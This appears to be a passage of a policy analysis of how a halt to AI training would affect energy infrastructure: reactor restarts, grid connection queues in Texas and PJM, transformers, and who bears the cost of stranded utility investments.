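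In September 2024 two members of the governor's nuclear advisory council toured the site. They found 14 warehouses, some with air-conditioned rooms, and workers still maintaining the emergency diesel generators. Unit 2 was about 48% complete. The exposed steel had only surface rust. *Evaluation of the Site Conditions of the Cancelled Units* (Lee and Little, 2024) says the site looked as if it had been shut for several months instead of seven years.

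But their visit lasted three hours, and they did not check the records that prove each part and weld meets nuclear standards. Little had also worked for Westinghouse, according to S&P Global (2025). Nuclear Engineering International's *VC Summer project restart challenged* reports that critics of the revival say reactor vessels and steam generators have been exposed to the weather for more than eight years. A short tour can't settle the dispute, and if the records are incomplete, a new owner may have to retest or replace parts that look sound.

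The equipment was nearly scrapped. Lee and Little understood that under the owners' agreements, everything still on the site would have become surplus in August 2025. Santee Cooper asked for bids in January 2025, and in October it chose Brookfield, the investment firm that owns Westinghouse. Under a December memorandum, Brookfield would pay $2.7 billion if it decided to build, and Santee Cooper would aim to keep a 25% share. The payment would reduce Santee Cooper's debt from the project to about $1 billion, according to States Newsroom's *Decision on potential $2.7B sale of SC nuclear reactors* (2026).

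Brookfield expects to decide in the first quarter of 2028 whether to go ahead. Since February 2026, crews have cleaned the site, put up scaffolding, scanned rooms and reviewed records, according to the Governor's Nuclear Advisory Council's *Fairfield Nuclear Project Update* (2026). The project still has no license or operator, and the first cost estimate is not due until the end of 2027. Brookfield has asked for a grid connection in 2031, so it would have to finish a half-built reactor within about three years of its decision. That looks very optimistic, since the Vogtle reactors each took about ten years to build.

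Even if the deal succeeds, waiting will have been expensive. At a discount rate of 8%, $2.7 billion received in early 2028 was worth about $1.2 billion in 2017, or 13% of what the owners had spent, before subtracting the cost of storage. Santee Cooper argues that its maintenance will make the reactors quicker and cheaper to complete. Without that maintenance, Brookfield would probably have nothing to buy. But storage could not preserve the workforce, which left within weeks, or the license, which was gone in two years.

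TVA's experience suggests that keeping the license matters. It shut a reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1985, kept the operating license and restarted the reactor in 2007 after spending about $1.9 billion. TVA also stopped building a reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee in the 1980s but kept the construction permit, resumed work in 2007 and opened the reactor in 2016. Finishing it cost $4.7 billion, nearly twice the 2007 estimate. Companies can therefore restart or finish a reactor after twenty idle years, but the work may take most of another decade.

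A two-year halt that began now would still be in effect on Brookfield's decision date. Brookfield has not committed construction money, so it could withdraw at little cost if the halt made future demand look too weak. If it did, Santee Cooper's customers would lose the $2.7 billion payment and keep paying for reactors that have never produced electricity.

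## Grid connections and transmission lines

Data centers with a working grid connection would usually keep it through a training halt, but many unfinished projects would lose their place in the connection queue. Grid operators increasingly make developers prove they are ready to use the power they requested, and a developer whose tenant has just left would struggle to do so.

### From request to energization

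A developer first asks the local utility or transmission company for a specific amount of power at a given place and date. Engineers study whether the grid could carry the extra load on its worst days, such as a hot afternoon with a major line out of service, and list the equipment it would need. If the developer accepts the price and date, it signs an agreement, pays for part or all of the work, and posts security in case it drops out. The transmission company then orders and installs the equipment. After final tests, the grid operator gives permission to energize the site, or switch on its power. The load then usually rises over several years as the owner adds chips.

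Some of the new equipment serves only the data center, mainly the substation beside it and the short line that connects it to the grid. The rest strengthens the shared network, and might include a rebuilt line between two cities or a larger transformer at a substation many miles away.

Suppose a 500 MW campus needs a substation and short line costing $100 million, plus $200 million in upgrades to the shared network. If the customer leaves after the work is finished, the substation has no use at that site unless another large customer takes it over. The upgraded lines carry power for everyone in the area, so they keep some of their value.

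How much value grid connections and transmission lines keep after a halt depends on whether the area needs the extra capacity. AES Ohio, a utility around Dayton, expects more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). If half of that load never came, the utility's existing customers would have to double their demand to replace it. Lines near a fast-growing city would fill up much sooner. Meanwhile, regulators would have to decide which customers pay for the unused capacity.

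### Who holds the connection during a halt

The right to a connection belongs to whoever signed the agreement, usually a developer or a cloud company and seldom the AI lab that rents the chips. Once a site is energized, its owner can usually keep the full capacity as long as it pays for it, even if some of the chips are idle. Before then, the owner has to meet deadlines that vary by location.

In Texas the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves about 90% of the state's load. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires customers of 75 MW or more to disclose details of their projects and to cut their use in some circumstances, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. ERCOT is now studying the waiting projects together in a one-time exercise called Batch Zero. A presentation by ERCOT (2026) lists what developers may have to show, depending on how they qualified:

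- control of the site, through a deed, lease or option to buy
- financial security, and payment toward the grid equipment
- orders for any equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive
- contracts with the builders of the data center and the substation
- a customer for the power

ERCOT disqualifies projects that fail the checks or don't respond. A developer that won't use the power itself may have to produce a binding contract with a company that will, and this requirement would cause the most trouble in a training halt. If the tenant canceled, the developer would have to find another while every AI company was cutting back. It could instead sell the project, normally by selling the company that holds the land and the grid connection agreement, but the buyer would face the same checks.

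PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, leaves most connection terms to local utilities. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, the utility Dominion asks customers to commit first to paying for engineering work, then to paying for construction even if they abandon the project, and finally to a contract to take service. A customer that stopped after the engineering stage would lose little money but have no firm claim to the power. Transferring a contract generally requires the utility's consent.

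Under PJM's rules, the owner of a closed power plant loses its connection rights after a year unless it has applied to reuse or transfer them. No matching rule covers data centers across the region, so whether a site kept its grid connection after sitting idle for two years would depend on the wording of its contract.

In Great Britain, a data center developer that wants to join the high-voltage network signs a connection agreement with the National Energy System Operator, posts security for the work and accepts deadlines for securing land, getting planning permission and starting construction. Since late 2023 the operator has been able to end the agreement if a customer misses a deadline by more than 60 days. A developer that stopped work for a two-year halt would have to negotiate new dates or risk losing its place. Other customers would want that place, since connection requests from large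 customers grew from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025.

Ireland's regulator decided in December 2025 that new data centers must provide generators or batteries that can match their demand and sell power into the market. If such a data center closed during a halt, its generators or batteries could still supply other customers.

Few developers would lose their connections in a six-month halt, because most could ask for an extension or post more security. A two-year halt would be much harder on projects that had not begun construction. In a ten-year halt, almost no developer would keep an unused place in the connection queue unless it found another kind of customer.

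### The federal rule

The US government has tried to make these local terms more uniform. In October 2025 the energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees transmission between states, to consider standard procedures for connecting large loads. The proposal generally covered customers above 20 MW and raised the question of whether they should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, according to FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*.

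On June 18, 2026, FERC opened separate proceedings for each regional grid operator under its authority, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). FERC has not turned the proposal into a single national rule. The law firm Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) explains that separate proceedings allow different terms for each operator and limit the risk of lawsuits. ERCOT is largely outside FERC's authority because the Texas grid has few links to other states.

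In its order to PJM, FERC found that PJM's existing rules appear unjust or unreasonable. It gave PJM and its transmission owners 60 days either to defend the lack of standard terms for large loads or to explain what changes would fix the problem. The changes could include a standard application process and an agreement that makes a large customer cover the cost of its upgrades. FERC suggested applying them to new sites of 50 MW or more.

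FERC also wants to avoid disrupting deals that companies have already signed or nearly finished. So if a halt began in the next year or two, most affected data centers would still be under the older local terms.

### The Texas pause

Texas is the closest thing to a real test. By the summer of 2026, customers had asked ERCOT to connect about 474 GW, roughly 90% of it for data centers. On June 10, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). On August 3, he ordered an audit of all data centers waiting to connect (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026).

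ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day and stopped giving large data centers and cryptocurrency mines permission to energize. Factories and data centers smaller than 75 MW could still connect. The pause affected 17 large projects that had finished every step except the last. They would draw 6.6 GW at full size, which they would take about five years to reach.

The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the order affected 49.8 GW of projects, about a fifth of planned data center capacity in the United States. The amount of power the pause kept from customers was much smaller. The table compares BloombergNEF's estimate with figures reported by Utility Dive and ERCOT.

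| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 474 GW | All connection requests to ERCOT |
| 49.8 GW | Texas data center projects affected, more than 70% of them at an early stage |
| 8.25 GW | New data center capacity that BloombergNEF expected by 2030 |
| 6.6 GW | Eventual peak of the 17 finished projects |
| 1.2 GW | New capacity that BloombergNEF expected between spring 2026 and early 2027 |

If the pause ended in early 2027, it would have delayed about 1.2 GW that would otherwise have been running, or 2% of the headline figure.

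BloombergNEF estimated that even that delay could cost up to $8 billion in revenue by the first quarter of 2027, assuming that 60% of the delayed capacity was for AI. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, gives the firm's estimate as up to $15 billion. If all the delayed capacity were for AI, the $8 billion figure would rise to about $13 billion, so different assumptions about AI's share could explain most of the gap.

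Both estimates depend on how much AI computing earns, which BloombergNEF assumes is $1.76 billion per gigawatt per month. With that much revenue at stake, a developer that already has a building and a customer will almost always wait out a pause of a few months.

### What happened after the order

On August 20 the Public Utility Commission of Texas let ERCOT keep processing large projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Projects due to energize in 2027 must first go through a grid stability study. ERCOT had asked for permission to include six projects totaling about 2 GW in the August study and up to 17 more, totaling 6.9 GW, in the November one. Without that permission, the projects could have missed their dates even if they passed the audit.

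ERCOT planned to spend the autumn collecting deeds, purchase orders and contracts, and inspecting some sites whose developers wanted power before April 2027. It gave developers a chance to explain any inconsistencies. Many projects already appeared unready. ERCOT had reviewed 290 technical models and found only about 18% acceptable the first time. Of 41 requests for exceptions to the Batch Zero rules, 21 came from projects that lacked a required connection study, and ERCOT did not plan to advance them.

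ERCOT plans to file the audit results on December 10, a week before the commission meets. No large data center was to receive permission to energize before the November election, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*, and ERCOT's own pause lasts until the audit is complete. The disqualifications will give the first good count of how many projects the order ended and how many it only delayed.

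The pause has also slowed the planning of power plants and lines. ERCOT recommended holding back its long-term load forecast until it knew which projects were real. Holding back the forecast delays ERCOT's reliability assessment and could delay a December report on whether the state will have enough power. The Batch Zero study will miss its April 9, 2027 deadline, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). A company deciding whether to build a gas plant in Texas therefore has to wait longer for a reliable estimate of demand.

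In September, Abbott also paused environmental permits for data centers. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reports that state regulators had resumed reviewing those permits by November 18. This did not lift ERCOT's separate pause on grid connections.

By then Abbott had lost the governorship to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. She has promised an immediate moratorium that would last until the legislature passes new protections. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she told a local television station it would apply to "any new permits". Her conditions include an end to subsidies, a say for local communities, and proof that households won't pay more for electricity or water.

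Hinojosa wants ERCOT to prioritize reliability and lower costs for Texans, but as of December 4 she had not set out a full plan for reforming it (Radcliffe, 2026, *Gina Hinojosa puts ERCOT on notice as Texas braces for winter*). The legislature meets in January for a regular session of 140 days. If approvals stayed on hold until the session ended, the pause would have lasted about ten months, and lawmakers might still not have agreed on anything.

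### Why a connection pause differs from a training halt

The 17 finished projects in Texas lack only permission, so their developers have good reason to keep their equipment and their place in line. During a training halt, similar projects might lack customers, and their developers might give up their place to avoid further payments.

The readiness checks in the Texas pause mostly remove projects that were never likely to open, but in a training halt they could remove serious projects whose tenants had left. The grid capacity could then go to factories or other customers, and rules written to discourage speculation would leave less power for AI when training resumed. To preserve that power, a government would have to exempt those projects or let them pay to keep their places.

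Abbott's order directly prevents a developer from delivering a building with working power. That gives the developer a better force majeure argument than a company would have under a training halt, because the company could still take electricity but would no longer need it for training. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026) that the order would disrupt existing deals and projects already under construction. Troutman Pepper Locke advised companies to check their change-in-law, force majeure and termination clauses.

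Texas is evidence of how quickly a government can stop new grid connections and how long it takes to restart them. ERCOT stopped approvals in a day, and the audit alone was due to take four months. Texas is a poor guide to how much demand a training halt would remove.

### The 191 GW at risk after the midterms

After the midterms, the analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data center capacity faced new risk, with the most in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). The estimate measures how much planned capacity is exposed to the change in politics, not how much is expected to be canceled, and it does not separate half-built campuses from proposals.

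The research firm Wood Mackenzie puts all disclosed data center capacity in the United States at 331 GW, with about 40%, or roughly 132 GW, under active development, according to the American Public Power Association. If Wood Mackenzie and Orennia counted similar projects, at least 59 GW of Orennia's total would be capacity that nobody is actively developing, even if every active project in the country were at risk. The inactive amount is probably much larger, since many active projects are in states where the election changed little.

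Orennia's figure is also a poor estimate of what a training halt would strand. A developer that couldn't build in Texas might move to another state, but moving wouldn't help during a national halt. On the other hand, a halt might spare a site that already had inference customers.

### Transformers and switchgear

When a developer abandons a site, the owner of the electrical equipment decides where it goes. A utility that owns the substation can often send the transformers to another project without selling them, while a developer that owns it can sell them to a utility, a factory or another data center.

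Large transformers are scarce, but they aren't interchangeable, because manufacturers build each one for particular voltages. A transformer that steps power down from 230 kilovolts can't connect to a 345-kilovolt line. The largest weigh hundreds of tons. To move one, a crew drains the oil, loads the transformer onto a special railcar or trailer, and refills and tests it at the new site. The whole process can take months. A transformer can spend years in storage if its owner keeps moisture out of the insulation.

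Switchgear, the cabinets of breakers and switches that control the flow of power, is easier to reuse. Many units come in standard sizes, and ones still in their crates can go almost anywhere with the same voltage and frequency. An owner who moves installed units loses the money spent on wiring and labor and has to test everything again.

Suppose half of the $100 million spent on the campus's substation and short line went to transformers, switchgear and other movable equipment. If that equipment sold for 90% of its purchase price and cost $5 million to remove and ship, the owner would recover $40 million. It would lose the other $60 million, including the $50 million spent on foundations, wires, poles and labor.

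In normal times the equipment might sell for more than it cost. A transformer for a 100 MW data center costs perhaps $5 million, about a hundredth of what a one-year delay would cost in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A developer with everything else in place would pay several times the list price to avoid a long wait. In a training halt, fewer developers would be in such a hurry, so this premium would shrink or disappear. Utilities would still buy transformers to replace old ones and connect new customers, and many already have growing equipment backlogs, according to Utility Dive.

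An owner that expected training to resume within a few years would keep a finished substation intact. Selling the parts would raise $40 million, but replacing the transformers could take two to four years. A 500 MW campus is worth tens of billions of dollars over its life, so even a small chance of needing the connection again would justify keeping the substation. Stripping it would make more sense in a ten-year halt, or if the campus had never been built.

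### Half-built lines

A half-built line can't carry power between the places it was meant to connect. Its owner can finish it, stop and keep the land rights, or cancel it and send the unused wire and towers elsewhere. As with a gas plant, the choice depends on whether the finished line would be worth more than the cost of the remaining work.

Transmission lines with many kinds of users would be safest in a training halt. In 2025 Texas regulators chose high-voltage lines to bring more power to the Permian Basin, where oil and gas companies are electrifying their equipment and data centers also want to build. If the data centers left, the oil companies would still need much of the capacity. A short line to one remote campus would have no other users, and its owner would probably stop building it unless it was nearly finished.

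Planners have canceled a major line over weak demand before. In 2007 PJM approved the Potomac-Appalachian Transmission Highline, a line of about 275 miles from West Virginia to Maryland. The recession then lowered PJM's demand forecasts, and it suspended the project in 2011 and canceled it in 2012. The developers had spent more than $100 million, mostly on planning and land, but had not built the line. In December 2023 PJM approved another long line across West Virginia and Maryland, largely to supply data centers in northern Virginia, and its builder had to find a new route and negotiate with landowners again.

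PJM's current plans depend heavily on data centers. According to FERC, PJM forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW. In a two-year halt, PJM would probably delay the lines that depend most on this growth but cancel few of them, because planners would expect some of the demand to return. In a ten-year halt, PJM would probably cancel many of the lines that were not yet under construction, and developers would have to start again on routes and permits when training resumed.

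## Who pays for utility investments that lose their purpose

If a training halt left a regulated utility with a plant or line that nobody needed, its customers would probably pay most of the cost. Regulators usually let a utility charge customers for investments that looked reasonable when it made them, but some states have made shareholders take the loss.

### How a regulated utility earns money

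A state regulator sets a utility's rates so that they bring in roughly this amount:

yearly revenue = running costs and taxes + depreciation + (rate base × allowed return)

The rate base is the money a utility has invested in approved plants, lines and other equipment and has not yet recovered. The utility recovers that money through depreciation over the life of the equipment, and investors earn the allowed return on the amount still unrecovered.

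Suppose a $1.2 billion gas plant enters the rate base with a 30-year life and an allowed return of 8%. In the first year, customers pay $40 million for depreciation and a $96 million return, on top of fuel and wages. After ten years, the plant's value in the rate base has fallen to $800 million and the yearly return to $64 million. Over 30 years, customers repay the $1.2 billion and pay a return of about $1.5 billion.

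A utility's profit therefore depends mainly on how much it has invested. In *Electric Utilities*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, Cohen (1998) explains that this gives utilities a reason to favor expensive equipment and little reason to cut costs. It also makes a data center that needs new plants and lines attractive to a utility.

### Prudence and "used and useful"

Regulators apply two tests to a failed investment. Under the prudence test, they consider whether the decision was reasonable given what the utility knew at the time. Under the "used and useful" test, they consider whether the asset serves customers now. An idle plant can fail the "used and useful" test even if the decision to build it was prudent.

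States combine the tests in different ways. The table shows three possible results for the $1.2 billion plant if a halt made it useless just after it opened. The last column uses a discount rate of 8% and ignores resale value.

| Regulator's decision | What customers pay | Investors' loss in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| The plant was prudent, so it stays in the rate base | The full cost plus a return | None |
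| Customers repay the cost over 10 years without a return | $120 million a year | About $395 million |
| The plant is not used and useful, so customers pay nothing | Nothing | $1.2 billion |

A utility that committed to a plant in 2025 for a data center with a signed contract would probably pass the prudence test. One that commits in 2027 may have to show that it considered the chance of a halt, since bills to pause AI development have now reached Congress. Regulators can also judge later decisions separately. If a utility kept building for a year after its only large customer left, they might approve what it spent before the halt and reject the rest.

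Few plants on the grid would become completely useless. If a halt left half of a plant's capacity unneeded, a regulator could treat that half as excess. In a case that reached the courts in 1981, Pennsylvania's regulator removed the excess part of a plant from the rate base but let the utility recover depreciation and running costs on the whole plant. For the $1.2 billion plant, the same treatment would cost investors $48 million in the first year and less each year after. A substation that served only an empty data center would be more likely to fail the test entirely.

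The length of the halt also affects who pays, because regulators usually reset a utility's main rates only every few years. A six-month halt might be over before anyone reviewed the plant, but a ten-year halt would last through several reviews.

### Duquesne Light v. Barasch

The leading American case on canceled plants concerns four nuclear reactors. In 1967 Duquesne Light and Pennsylvania Power joined other utilities in planning seven reactors to meet a forecast rise in electricity demand. The group canceled four of them in 1980, after the oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island had changed the outlook for electricity demand and nuclear power. Duquesne had spent about $35 million on the four and Pennsylvania Power almost $10 million.

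The state's regulator found that the companies had acted prudently throughout and stopped work at the right time, and it let them recover the money from customers over ten years. But a month before it issued Duquesne's order, the legislature had barred utilities from charging for any plant not yet "used and useful in service to the public." Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that the law blocked the payments, and the companies argued that blocking them took their property without compensation.

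In *Duquesne Light Company v. Barasch* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the utilities. It held that the Constitution protects a utility from rates that are unreasonably low overall, but does not guarantee repayment of each prudent investment. Duquesne's investment in the canceled reactors equaled only 1.9% of its rate base, and losing the payments reduced its allowed revenue by 0.4%. The company could still earn a return of more than 16% on its shareholders' money.

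A halt could cause much larger losses. Suppose a utility has a $5 billion rate base, funds half of it with debt at 5% interest, and is allowed an overall return of 8%. After paying interest, it earns 11% on its shareholders' $2.5 billion. If the regulator removed 1.9% of the rate base, the shareholders would still earn 10.7%. If it removed $2 billion of plants and lines built for data centers, they would earn 4.6%, less than the 5% paid to lenders, and would also lose much of the money they had invested. A court might well find such a removal unconstitutional.

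The justices also warned that a state would raise "serious constitutional questions" if it switched arbitrarily between methods, making investors bear the losses from bad investments but denying them the gains from good ones. A legislature that wants shareholders to carry the risk of a halt would be safer passing that rule before a halt begins. Pennsylvania changed course in 1985 with a law that let its regulator approve repayment of prudent investments in plants that utilities later canceled, but the law came too late to help Duquesne.

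### Abandoned transmission lines

Federal rules are more favorable to owners of transmission lines. FERC, which sets most transmission rates, may let an owner recover all prudent costs of a project "cancelled or abandoned due to factors beyond the control" of the utility, according to the rule in the eCFR, the online collection of federal regulations.

An owner can ask for this protection before it starts building. If it later abandons the project, it must file again to prove that the cause was outside its control and that it spent the money prudently, as projectfinance.law's *FERC Incentives for New Transmission Lines May Help Secure Early Financing* explains. It must also propose how to divide the cost among customers. An owner that did not ask in advance can still apply afterward.

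Such requests are common. In 2014, FERC gave the California utility PG&E advance approval for a line that PG&E was developing with a partner (FERC 2020). FERC's *Order on Abandoned Plant Incentive* (2025) addresses a similar request for projects that Niagara Mohawk is developing to meet New York State's policy goals.

The developers of the Potomac-Appalachian line, which PJM canceled in 2012, asked for about $121 million. They recovered most of it but, after a long dispute, lost their claim to about $6 million they had spent on winning political and public support. PJM served about 60 million people, so the canceled line cost about $2 per person. Customers rarely notice a charge that small, which may be one reason the rule has lasted.

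If PJM canceled a line because a halt had reduced its demand forecast, the owner could easily show that the cause was outside its control. That would be harder to show if the owner abandoned the line while PJM still wanted it. Either way, customers would probably pay for the canceled transmission under FERC's rule, even in a state that would make shareholders pay for a canceled power plant.

### The default of 1983

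The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS) was a group of public utilities that set out to build five nuclear plants in the 1970s. It had no shareholders, so any loss had to fall on its customers, its lenders or the government.

The demand forecasts behind the plants were partly circular. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the region's dams, prepared forecasts for many small utilities. The utilities passed those forecasts to an industry committee, which added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville, according to a history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body. The totals were 600 to 1,600 MW too high each year. Today's connection queues can similarly overstate demand when several utilities count the same data center.

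Bonneville backed the debt for the first three plants, so its customers would repay it through their power rates even if WPPSS never finished building them. Tax rules prevented the same arrangement for plants 4 and 5, so 88 utilities signed contracts to pay for those two themselves, whether or not the plants ever ran. WPPSS then sold $2.25 billion in bonds backed by the contracts.

By 1981, finishing plants 4 and 5 would have cost almost $12 billion. WPPSS canceled them in January 1982, when one was 24% complete and the other 16%, according to the magazine Financial History (2022). In June 1983, the Washington Supreme Court ruled that many of the utilities had lacked the legal power to sign the contracts, partly because they had promised to pay for a share of a plant instead of for electricity. The utilities stopped paying, and WPPSS defaulted on the bonds.

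The bondholders sued almost everyone involved, including the utilities, the engineers, the underwriters and Bonneville. *In Re Wash. Public Power Supply Sys. SEC. Lit* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 1989) lists settlements of more than $580 million before interest and earlier ones of nearly $107 million. Financial History gives a total of $750 million before legal costs, a third of what the bondholders had lent. The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* puts their recovery at about 10 cents on the dollar, which is too low as a share of the principal but fits if the debt includes the $5 billion of interest they were due.

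Holders of bonds for the first three Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS) plants lost nothing. WPPSS finished plant 2 in 1984 but stopped work on plant 1 at 63% complete and on plant 3 at 76%. By the mid-1980s, ratepayers had put nearly $5 billion into the two unfinished plants, according to a WPPSS annual report. WPPSS preserved them for about a decade in case demand recovered, then canceled them in 1994. Bonneville's customers will be paying off the debt until 2044, more than 60 years after work on plant 1 stopped.

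The same organization canceled four similar plants, but who bore the losses differed between plants because only one of the two sets of contracts was enforceable. A lender to a public utility that is building for data centers should therefore check whether the utility has the legal power to make its promises.

Customer-owned utilities have no outside shareholders to absorb a loss. The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative expected data centers to account for more than 95% of its energy sales by 2032, according to Utility Dive. It buys its power wholesale, so it has no plants of its own that could sit idle, but its other members would be a very small group to share the cost of unused substations and supply contracts.

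### Stranded costs in the 1990s

In the 1990s many states let customers choose their electricity supplier. Competition was likely to push prices below what some utilities needed to recover the cost of old nuclear plants and expensive long-term contracts. Most national estimates of the resulting stranded costs fell between $100 billion and $200 billion, according to Cohen.

The utilities argued that they had accepted limited profits and a duty to serve everyone in return for repayment of their costs. Opponents replied that the law had promised only a reasonable chance of recovery. Cohen concluded that whether to compensate the utilities was mostly a question of fairness, because compensation would have little effect on which plants ran efficiently. She found a stronger case for compensation when the government had required an investment than when the utility had chosen it. By that reasoning,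 a plant that a regulator ordered for data centers would deserve more protection in a halt than one that a utility had pushed for.

Most states that opened their markets made customers pay for these investments. Rhode Island added 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour to the price of electricity. Michigan charged customers who switched suppliers. California cut small customers' rates by 10% but financed the cut with about $6 billion in bonds, which the same customers repaid through their bills, according to the National Center for Policy Analysis, a free-market think tank.

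A 1998 settlement let the Pennsylvania utility PP&L collect $2.97 billion from customers over about eleven years. Much of the money was for the Susquehanna nuclear plant, which now belongs to Talen and supplies power to Amazon. Customers paid because regulators expected the plant to be worth less than its cost, but when it became valuable again, the gain went to its new owners. A state that made customers pay for plants stranded by a training halt could avoid this outcome by requiring the plants' owners to share profits with them if AI demand returned.

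The table compares how the losses fell in these disputes.

| Investment | Amount | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Duquesne's and Pennsylvania Power's shares of four canceled reactors | $44 million | Shareholders |
| WPPSS plants 4 and 5 | $2.25 billion in bonds | Bondholders for about two-thirds; utilities, advisers and others for the rest |
| WPPSS plants 1 and 3 | Nearly $5 billion by the mid-1980s | Bonneville's customers |
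| Stranded costs of the 1990s | Estimates mostly of $100–200 billion | Mainly customers, with shareholders paying part |

Taxpayers usually share these losses less visibly. A company that writes off an investment pays less tax. At today's federal rate of 21%, the Treasury covers about a fifth of what shareholders lose if the company has enough profit to use the deduction.

### Why merchant generators' losses fall on investors

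A merchant generator has no rate base, so its shareholders lose first and its lenders second. Suppose a merchant company built the $1.2 billion gas plant with $700 million of borrowed money. If a halt reduced the plant's value to $700 million, the shareholders would lose all $500 million they invested, and the lenders could recover everything. If the value fell to $300 million, the lenders would also lose $400 million.

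Talen, which owns the Susquehanna plant, went bankrupt in 2022, and its unsecured lenders exchanged more than $1 billion of debt for shares in the company. Pennsylvania's electricity customers did not have to rescue the plant a second time. The new shareholders later gained when data centers raised the value of the plant's power.

A merchant generator's losses can still affect customers. If several plants close, electricity prices can rise for the remaining customers. Taxpayers could also lose money where the government is a lender, as it is for all three reactor restarts.

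### Would the government owe compensation?

If AI companies stopped training voluntarily, the government would owe them and their suppliers nothing. If it ordered a halt, the owners of data centers and power plants might claim that it had taken their property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but courts seldom require payment when a law only makes property less profitable.

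Under *Penn Central* (1978), courts decide whether a regulation is a taking by weighing the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A data center that could still run existing models would keep much of its value, which would weaken its owner's claim. A temporary halt would be even harder to challenge. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

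A utility would have an even weaker claim than the AI company, because the order would not restrict its plants. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel cheaply, but the government took over the steelmaker's output during the First World War. The Supreme Court refused to compensate the buyer, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract. A utility that lost a customer to a training halt would be in a similar position. It would have a better legal argument against its regulator, if the regulator then refused to let it charge reasonable rates.

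Germany compensated power companies when it closed their nuclear plants early. A 2002 law had set how much more electricity each plant could produce. In late 2010 parliament extended the plants' lives, but a few months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the government reversed the extension and set fixed closing dates. Germany's constitutional court upheld the closures in 2016 but required compensation for some of the output that the 2002 law had promised and the companies could no longer produce, and for money they had spent relying on the extension.

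In March 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies a total of about €2.43 billion:

| Company | Payment |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

The companies dropped their lawsuits, and Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, also ended an international arbitration case seeking several billion euros. A foreign owner of an American data center might be able to bring a similar case if an investment treaty covered the investment.

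The German companies had unusually strong claims, because the state had promised them specific amounts of output and then closed the plants itself. No American law guarantees a utility that AI companies will keep training. An owner would have a better case if the government had broken a contract with it.

Congress could still choose to pay, perhaps to win support for a halt. But utilities and AI companies would build more freely if they expected taxpayers to cover the loss. Covering only money spent before a fixed date would reduce that problem.

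### The arguments today

The law requires utilities to serve every customer in their territory, and utilities say this forces them to build. *Statutes Prohibiting Cost Recovery for Cancelled Nuclear Power Plants*, by Olson, describes how utilities trying to meet this duty ordered more than 200 reactors in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when demand forecasts were high. A utility that refused to prepare for a data center and then ran short of power would also face complaints.

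But utilities profit from building, and their duty to serve customers does not require them to believe every forecast. Jacobs (2026), in *Will Electric Companies Protect Consumer Bills From Data Centers?*, argues for the Union of Concerned Scientists that power companies see data centers as a rare chance to increase sales and profits. Research cited by Earthjustice (2025), an environmental law group, found that utilities in PJM have overestimated demand almost every time in the past two decades. The duty to serve is therefore a good defense for building a plant only when a customer has committed, rather than merely inquired.

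Consumer advocates say that shareholders should take the loss because their return already pays them for risk. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that rarely sides with consumer groups, made the same argument about stranded costs in the 1990s. Duquesne's case gives some idea of how much shareholders are paid for risk, since they could earn about 16% when the company's debt cost about 9%.

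Utilities reply that regulators cap their profits in good years, so investors who also had to absorb the worst losses would demand a higher return. That could cancel out much of the benefit to customers. If a regulator refused to let a utility recover $500 million, for example, investors might demand an extra half a percentage point on its $10 billion rate base. Customers would then pay $50 million more each year, which over 20 years has a present value of about $490 million.

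Nobody knows how strongly investors would react, and some economists expect little effect. The consumer advocates' argument is most convincing in a state that already applies the used and useful test, because investors there knew the risk when they bought their shares. The argument is weaker in a state that has always let utilities recover prudent investments and changes its rules only after a halt.

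Data center companies say they pay their share and that other customers benefit from equipment built for data centers. At a Pennsylvania hearing in 2025, Amazon told regulators that its facilities lead to investment that reduces outages for everyone, and Google said data centers can help stabilize the grid. Earthjustice replied that it is unclear whether such upgrades improve service or only prevent the new load from making it worse. Jacobs has identified billions of dollars of planned transmission equipment in PJM whose only purpose is to connect data centers. He also says meeting data centers' demand adds as much as $9 billion a year to the region's bills.

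Both sides can be right at different times. Suppose a utility's existing customers pay $700 million a year for its plants and lines. Data centers arrive, the utility's yearly costs rise to $1 billion, and the data centers pay $350 million of that. The other customers pay the remaining $650 million, which is $50 million less than before. If the data centers leave and the utility can't cut its costs or sell the spare capacity, the other customers have to pay the full $1 billion, 43% more than before the data centers came.

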